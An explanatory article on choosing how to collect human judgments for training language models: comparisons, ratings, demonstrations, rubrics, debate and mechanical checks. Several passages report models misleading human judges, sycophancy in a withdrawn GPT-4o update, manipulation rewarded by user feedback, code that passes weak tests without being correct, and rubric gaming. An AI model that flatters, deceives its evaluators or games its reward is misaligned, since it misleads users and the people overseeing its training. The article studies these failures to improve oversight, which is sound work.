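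Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three experiments, without human judges. They found that the software also cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but they did not test how much this mattered. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, since real judges often can't check everything, but the original paper doesn't mention this.

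The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary preference-based training makes models misleading. It is better evidence of what happens when neither the model nor the source of its reward can distinguish true from false, since training can then reward only persuasiveness. The human judgments are still valid measurements of those particular models, and they show that people given three minutes and a persuasive argument can do worse than chance.

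In another check, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actual correctness. The models then gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Chandna and colleagues accept that training for approval has already produced misleading models in commercial products, but they attribute this to feedback from users, not from hired annotators. The best-known case of excessive approval-seeking is an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew the update in April 2025 because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable.

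The signal in this case was users' approval of single answers, although people sometimes cite the case as a failure of human comparisons. A thumbs-up is a two-level rating from the person the answer flatters, and only users who choose to click give one. A hired labeller comparing two replies to somebody else's business plan has less reason to enjoy the praise.

Comparing answers might not have prevented the problem, since users could also have preferred the more flattering of two answers. The case shows that it matters who gives the judgment, whatever form the judgment takes. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) warn in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training on users' approval rewards a model for manipulating the users most vulnerable to it.

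### Helping the judge find the flaw

If judges miss a flaw, a developer can help them find it. A simple calculation shows why this can work better than hiring more judges. Suppose one of two medical replies contains a wrong dose but is better written. A judge notices the wrong dose 20% of the time and otherwise picks the better-written reply 70% of the time. The judge is then right in

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 44%

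of cases, and a majority of five such judges is right only 39% of the time. Now suppose a second AI system writes a critique of each reply, and the critique reveals the wrong dose in 60% of the cases the judge would have missed. Judges now notice it 68% of the time, and each is right in

0.68 + 0.32 × 0.30 = 78%

of cases. A majority of five is right 92% of the time. The critique has made additional judges useful again.

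The example assumes the critique raises no false alarms. A critic that complains about correct doses could mislead judges just as a persuasive answer does. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Si and colleagues that found language models help people verify facts except when the models are convincingly wrong. A critique is safest when it points to something the judge can confirm, such as a line in a dosage table.

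In debate, a related idea, two AI systems defend opposite answers and a person decides which is right. If one debater invents a quotation from a 5,000-token story, the other can point this out, and the judge has to check only one passage. This works less well if the dispute depends on something the judge can't understand. In 2024 Khan and colleagues reported that debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers.

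Wen and colleagues recommend more research on both methods. They note that in 2022 Saunders and colleagues tested critiques on subtle, misleading errors, but that most other work on assisting judges has not tested its methods on such errors. These errors matter most, because a judge doesn't need help to reject an obviously bad answer.

Simpler changes to the task have had mixed results. When Hosking and colleagues had people look for particular kinds of error before rating quality, the errors they marked had more influence on their ratings. But people can't mark an error they don't recognise, even with a checklist. In *Style Over Substance*, judging each quality separately improved evaluations by language models but not those by crowdworkers.

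More time helps only if judges use it. The crowdworkers who checked facts for Hosking and colleagues had no three-minute limit, but they were paid by the pair, so every search lowered their hourly pay. A developer who wants careful checking could pay by the hour or reward judges for finding errors planted in the answers.

### Trying the product out

Judges can often use software instead of reading its code. A game's code may look fine even though the game freezes when the player reaches the second level. Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, collected 6,858 comparisons from an Arena service where people ask for a website, get two versions and vote for one. They kept only votes from people who had used the sites for one to ten minutes, and removed ties.

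The study didn't compare these votes with votes from people who had seen only the code or a picture, so we can't tell how much trying the sites improved human judgment. It did test how well AI judges could predict the votes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash predicted 65.6% of them correctly from the code alone, 67.6% when it also saw a screenshot, and 69.1% when it also saw a recording of an AI agent using the sites. The recordings didn't improve the predictions of another judge, GPT 5.6 Luna.

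The benefit was clearer for specific faults. Chi and colleagues had people check whether features of games worked, such as whether the player could stand on a platform. The best AI judge identified 63% of the broken features from the code alone and 71% when it also played the game. It recognised about nine in ten working features either way.

Showing the reward model the product in use also weakened the reward for length. Chi and colleagues trained one model with a reward model that saw only code and another with a reward model that saw only recordings. The second model wrote 36% less code, and 11.5% of its websites failed to build, compared with 18.7% for the first. Such gains are to be expected when judgments depend on whether a website works rather than how much code it has.

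Even ten minutes of use won't reveal hidden faults such as unsafe password storage.

### When a computer can check every step

A mechanical check can sometimes replace human judgment of correctness. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Someone reading one line every five seconds for 2,000 hours a year would need almost 12 years to finish it.

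Comparing this proof with another would have been a hopeless way to find out whether it was right. Instead, the volunteers and researchers who develop Lean and Mathlib, its library of mathematics, certified it the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things that they established:

- Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis is correct.
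- The code compiles without errors.
- The code proves exactly that statement.
- Several independent programs accept the proof.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 parts of the proof compiled and that one independent checker went through all of it in under 28 minutes. The checker rejects a proof if any step doesn't follow, however long, confident or elegantly formatted the proof is.

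People still had to do the first task on the list, because a computer can confirm that a proof establishes a statement but not that the statement means what mathematicians intend. The task was manageable here because the statement is short and experts had examined it carefully before anyone had a proof.

The checkers are software too, and can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a run of bugs found in Lean's core and other proof checkers in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem, though Breitner had seen no system try this unprompted. He therefore wrote a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, and the Lean community used it to check the Riemann proof.

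A mechanical check catches only the errors it tests for. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the reward for programs was also mechanical, but it used only two simple tests, while the full set averaged 34. The model learned to write programs that passed simple tests without being correct. Lean, by contrast, checks every step of a proof. Most work has no such exact test, but a developer can still check parts of it mechanically, such as by looking up the dose in a medical reply, and ask people only about the rest.

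Even in mathematics, people can compare explanations. The Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to work that explains the proof's new ideas, and no proof checker can determine which of two correct explanations is easier to follow.

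## Choosing what to ask people for when training frontier models

Most work has no checker as exact as Lean, so developers of frontier models, the most capable of the day, still need people's judgment. OpenAI asked InstructGPT's contractors for demonstrations and comparisons. Developers today can also ask people to correct a model's answers or write criteria for an AI judge, and they have to divide people's limited hours among these four tasks.

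### What developers disclose

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models, for fields such as mathematics and coding, and then trained a single model to match them. DeepSeek fine-tuned each specialist before training it with reinforcement learning. Where answers were easy to check, simple rules or test cases supplied the reward. For other tasks, DeepSeek dropped the usual reward model, which needs many human judgments. Instead, the model in training judged the answers itself using rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer, and was also trained to judge better. The company reports needing only "a minimal set of diverse human annotations", but doesn't specify how many, or whether people compared, rated or wrote answers.

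Anthropic and Google still collect human preferences. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that crowd workers help improve its models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Anthropic also trains its models to follow the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution, but doesn't explain how much of that training depends on people's choices. Google (2026) lists human-preference data among the post-training data for Gemini, alongside instruction tuning data and reinforcement learning data. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* uses almost the same wording, which leaves out what people were judging and how much their choices mattered.

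It is less clear what OpenAI asks people for. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes better alignment partly to changes in how OpenAI grades answers during reinforcement learning, but doesn't specify whether people, AI judges or automatic checks do the grading. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that experienced professionals created data representing real knowledge work. They may have written reports, compared them or listed what a good one should contain.

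Outsiders can tell that human comparisons are still used, but they can't tell from official forms what share of training depends on them. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, includes "preference data used during reinforcement learning", which could come from people or from AI systems. The questionnaire that Google answered for Stanford University's transparency index puts people who create data and people who annotate it in the same category, so even a complete answer would not separate demonstrations from judgments.

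### Rewards from written criteria

A rubric for a question about a new medicine might have three criteria: the dose is correct, the reply warns about alcohol, and a patient could follow it. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual scoring method:

score = (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)

Each z is 1 if the reply meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is the weight of that criterion. Suppose the weights are 6 for the right dose, 3 for the warning and 1 for clarity. A clear reply with the right dose but no warning scores (6 + 0 + 1) / 10 = 0.7, and a clear reply with the warning but the wrong dose scores 0.4.

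These scores show that the reply with the right dose is better, as a comparison would, but they also show what is wrong with each reply, which a developer can't recover from the comparison. Like ratings, the scores let a developer reject every reply below 0.7, and the weights can make a dangerous mistake count for much more than an awkward sentence. However, the scores reflect only the criteria that whoever wrote the rubric included. A person who compares the replies directly may notice that one is condescending, which none of the three criteria covers.

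Reinforcement learning produces far too many answers for people to score, so people usually write the criteria, or supply examples for an AI system to write them from, and an AI judge applies them to each new answer. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls frequent human feedback throughout training infeasible and reports a small check of its AI judge. Two of the researchers used the same rubrics as the judge to score answers from 24 randomly chosen points in training. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judge's scores differed from theirs by 0.095 on average. That is close enough to tell a good answer from a bad one, but not to distinguish two answers whose true scores differ by 0.05.

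Training on rubrics can work well outside mathematics and coding. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reports strong gains in medicine and science, including on a multiple-choice science test, which suggests the models learned more than how to please a judge with a checklist. Language models wrote those rubrics, which predicted human preferences better when the models had a reference answer in place of an expert's advice. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) tested the value of human authors more directly by comparing models trained on human-written rubrics with models trained on rubrics that OpenAI's o3-mini wrote for the same prompts. The human rubrics gave better results, often by a significant margin.

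Criteria also have to fit the question. For long research reports, *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) found that general criteria written by people predicted readers' choices hardly better than chance. The researchers then used human comparisons to train a model that writes separate criteria for each question. Those criteria predicted about 65% of choices correctly, which is still modest. In this method, comparisons determine what is rewarded by training the model that writes the criteria, rather than by training a reward model.

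Comparing answers can also reveal criteria that a rubric's writer forgot. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation*, an AI system compared pairs of answers during training and added new criteria to the human list. Hsee's students needed a second dictionary to see that 10,000 entries was not many. Similarly, a writer who has only imagined the possible answers may need to compare real ones to notice which criteria are missing.

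Another weakness is that fixed weights don't suit every situation. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) deals with AI agents that must repair damage, such as a deleted file. People may weigh the same criteria differently depending on what went wrong. Speed might matter most after an agent has sent a private document to a stranger, and thoroughness after it has corrupted a database. A reward model trained on people's comparisons can learn these shifts, while an AI judge given only the list of criteria has to guess them.

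Finally, models can learn to satisfy the criteria without becoming more useful. An answer that mentions everything a rubric might ask for will score well even if it is tiresome to read. To address this problem, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) deducted points for answers longer than 4,096 tokens, with the penalty rising linearly to 0.5 points at 8,192. But this doesn't penalize a 4,000-token answer that makes the same point three times.

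### How AI judges respond to the form of the question

AI judges also do better when they can compare answers. *MENLO* (2025) tested them on answers in 47 languages, with and without human-written five-point guidelines. The guidelines made the judges about 2.5 percentage points better at identifying the preferred answer when they scored answers one at a time, but only about one point better when they saw both. Seeing a second answer apparently provides some of the same guidance as the written guidelines.

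Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, found a larger difference while training a small model to give personal advice. They wanted an AI judge to measure how closely the model's approach matched a human adviser's, for example in how much it comforted or challenged the person. Two AI judges put 75% of pairs in the same order when they scored each reply separately, and 88% when they compared each reply directly with the human one.

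AI judges can agree with each other without agreeing with people, and the same project measured both kinds of agreement. Its AI judges ranked 72–73% of pairs as most human raters did. The researchers also had one AI judge pick the best of 64 replies and used another to score how much better the chosen replies were. The improvement was only 56% as large by the second judge's scores as by the first's. The gap probably came partly from noise and partly from biases specific to the first judge, which reinforcement learning would exploit. A developer who uses AI judges therefore needs some human judgments throughout training to check whether people also think the answers are improving.

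### Which form suits which task

The table below shows which form of judgment the evidence favours. "Easy" means differences in quality are clear in the output, and "hard" means they are small or hard to notice. "Inferred" marks choices that no experiment has tested directly.

| Task | Judge | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simple quality, such as how positive a phrase is | Novice | Quick rating | Comparison |
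| | Expert | Quick rating (inferred) | Comparison or a fine rating scale |
| Style of a chatbot's reply | Novice | Comparison, or one person's ratings of both replies | Comparison with strength |
| | Expert | Comparison (inferred) | Comparison with written reasons (inferred) |
| Essays and translations | Novice | Comparison (inferred) | None: ask an expert (inferred) |
| | Expert | Two or three quick ratings | Errors marked side by side |
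| Specialist facts and reasoning | Novice | Comparison | None: ask an expert |
| | Expert | Demonstration (inferred) | Correction or rubric (inferred) |
| Software | Novice | Comparison after use (inferred) | None: run automatic tests |
| | Expert | Automatic tests | Tests, then confirming bugs that an AI system reports (inferred) |
| A fixed format, or behaviour the model never produces | Anyone who can produce it | Demonstration (inferred) | Demonstration |

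Ten of the 22 cells rest on inference, and six of those concern experts, whose time costs the most. Researchers have mostly used students and crowdworkers as judges when testing comparison against rating, because they are easy to recruit. School examiners are the main exception, and their quick level marks took about half as long as comparisons and did as well.

The entries for specialist facts depend heavily on difficulty. Novices' comparisons are useful when bad answers look bad, as in the mathematics exercise, but close to useless when a confident reply gives the wrong dose. The table suggests demonstrations from experts for short facts such as a dose. For a 30-page report, correcting the model's draft should be quicker than writing a demonstration.

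### Running a pilot

Shah and colleagues recommend choosing between comparisons and ratings by first measuring how noisy each is on a few items with known answers. A developer training a model to answer patients' questions about medicines, for example, can include demonstrations in the same test.

The developer first needs pairs of replies in which one is known to be better. Pharmacists can write a correct reply and then make a copy with one planted mistake, such as a wrong dose. In some pairs, the copy should also be longer, more confident or better written than the original. The pilot needs these pairs to test whether such qualities lead judges to choose the wrong reply.

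The developer then randomly assigns each judge one of three jobs. Some compare the two replies in each pair. Others rate replies one at a time. Each of these judges rates both replies in a pair, but at different points in the session, so that a harsh judge is equally harsh to both. The rest write their own replies to the questions. Pharmacists who don't know where each reply came from then compare these demonstrations with the model's replies. If the demonstrations win only half the time, the model has little to gain from imitating them.

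Ratings count as correct when the reply without the mistake gets the higher score, and a tie counts as half an error. Suppose these are the results:

| Job | Correct | Time per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing | 75% | 5 minutes |
| Rating both replies | 71% | 6 minutes |

The number of judgments needed to establish which of two replies is better falls roughly with the square of the judges' lead over guessing. The value of a minute's work is therefore roughly proportional to

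(percentage correct − 50)² / minutes

which is 25² / 5 = 125 for comparing and 21² / 6 = 74 for rating. A minute of comparing is worth about 1.7 times as much. This calculation gives ratings no credit for showing how large a difference is or whether either reply is acceptable, so a developer who needs to know those things might still choose ratings. For items close in quality, the noise threshold worked out from Shah and colleagues' model is a useful second check.

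A pilot has to be fairly large to be reliable. With 100 independent judgments, a result of 75% has a margin of error of about 8.5 points, too wide to distinguish 75% from 71%. With 400, the margin is about 4 points, which is barely enough. In this example, collecting 400 comparisons, 400 pairs of ratings, and 40 demonstrations that take 40 minutes each would take 100 hours in total.

The comparisons should include several votes on the same pairs, for example three votes on each of 130 pairs. If judges are right 75% of the time and make independent errors, the majority of three will be right on about 84% of pairs. If the majority is barely more accurate than a single judge, the judges are making the same mistakes, and the developer should find out what is misleading them before paying for more votes.

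Planted mistakes may be easier to spot than the ones a model makes, so a developer can add some real model errors that experts found after a long search.

### Spending 1,000 hours

With 1,000 hours of human work, the developer could collect 1,500 demonstrations at 40 minutes each or 12,000 comparisons at 5 minutes each. The comparisons could be single votes on 12,000 pairs or three votes on each of 4,000 pairs.

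If judges are right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right with a probability of

0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.84

because either all three are right or exactly two are. The gain depends entirely on independence. Suppose instead that a quarter of the pairs contain a flaw that nobody notices, hidden by better writing, and that everyone judges the other pairs correctly. Each judge is still right 75% of the time, but all three always vote the same way, so the majority is also right 75% of the time. The second and third votes have cost 667 hours and changed nothing.

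Real errors are probably somewhere in between. Suppose judges are right 90% of the time on four-fifths of the pairs, but only 15% of the time on the rest, where something misleads them. Their average is again 75%. A majority of three is right on 97% of the ordinary pairs and 6% of the misleading ones:

| Judges' errors | One vote, 12,000 pairs | Three votes, 4,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 75% | 84% |
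| Partly shared | 75% | 79% |
| Completely shared | 75% | 75% |

In the middle row, even a thousand votes per pair would not raise accuracy above 80%.

Single votes are usually better for training than majority verdicts, even when errors are independent. On the measure from the pilot, 12,000 votes at 75% accuracy score 12,000 × 0.25² = 750, while 4,000 majority verdicts at 84% score about 4,000 × 0.34² = 470. A reward model can average out random errors across many similar pairs, so it gains more from new pairs than from more accurate verdicts on old ones. Repeated votes make sense when suitable pairs are scarce, or when the developer wants to find disputed pairs and send them to an expert.

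Whether to buy demonstrations depends on how much better people write than the model does. Suppose the quality of the model's answers is normally distributed, and judges pick the better of two random answers 75% of the time. Their impressions then correlate with true quality at about 0.71. The better of two answers is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the model's mean, so the one judges pick is 0.71 × 0.56, or 0.40, above it. An expert whose answers are one standard deviation better than the model's can write better examples than this, but only one for every eight comparisons they could make. Once the model writes as well as the expert, another demonstration adds almost nothing, while choosing between two of the model's answers still gains 0.40 standard deviations.

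### Combining demonstrations, judgments and criteria

This is why demonstrations usually come first, followed by comparisons or other judgments. The order helps less if the demonstrations are poor. Kumar and colleagues first trained their advice model to imitate Reddit replies. Imitation made the model's approach more varied, but much of its challenging advice became cynical. When 178 people experienced in giving advice ranked the results, they put each imitating model above the original in only 23–26% of rankings.

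Kumar and colleagues did better when they used the human replies as a guide rather than as text to copy. The original model wrote six replies to each problem, three of them with a hint about the approach the human adviser had taken. An AI judge chose the reply whose approach was closest to the human's, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those choices. They then used reinforcement learning, with an AI judge scoring five aspects of quality, such as truthfulness and fit of tone. In a new test with 159 people, raters expected the new model's advice to help more in the long run than the original's, and liked the two about equally at first reading. They also thought the new model's advice was more likely to do harm. Nobody followed the advice, so the study measured only what raters expected. But it shows that a model can benefit from learning one thing from people, such as when to challenge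 someone, even if it already writes better than they do.

An expert's correction serves as both a demonstration and a comparison, but experts can also just explain what is wrong and leave the rewriting to the model. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) presents a method for fields where experts can judge answers well but have time to review only a few. The experts' written comments shape an automatic reward, the model trains on it, and the experts then comment on a few of the new answers. A comment such as "this dose is for adults, but the patient is six" gives much more information than a click on the better reply. Because the experts keep seeing new answers, they may also notice when the model starts to exploit the reward.

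Asking labellers how much better an answer is adds little time to a comparison. Whitfill and Slocum's labellers reported a range of increases with 8% in the middle. At 8%, the 1,000 hours would yield about 11,100 comparisons instead of 12,000. The gain from asking was small in the HelpSteer2-Preference project, but the strength of a preference matters more when a few mistakes are far worse than the rest.

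Rubrics are a good use of experts' time because one rubric can score every answer the model ever gives to that prompt. If an expert needs 30 minutes to write one, 1,000 hours would buy 2,000. Ordinary users can then compare answers on what the criteria leave out, such as whether the tone is pleasant. The 1,000 hours could go to a combination like this one, where the times for rubrics and corrections are guesses that the pilot should replace:

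| Work | Hours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 100 | Error and time for each method |
| Demonstrations, 40 minutes each | 200 | 300 demonstrations |
| Rubrics, 30 minutes each | 150 | 300 rubrics |
| Corrected answers, 15 minutes each | 100 | 400 corrections |
| Comparisons with strength, 5.4 minutes each | 450 | 5,000 comparisons |

No published experiment shows that this division is best, and the pilot may change it completely. If the model already writes as well as the experts, the 200 hours for demonstrations would be better spent on comparisons. If judges keep missing the same planted mistakes, most of the 450 hours for comparisons should go to rubrics and corrections by people who can spot those mistakes.
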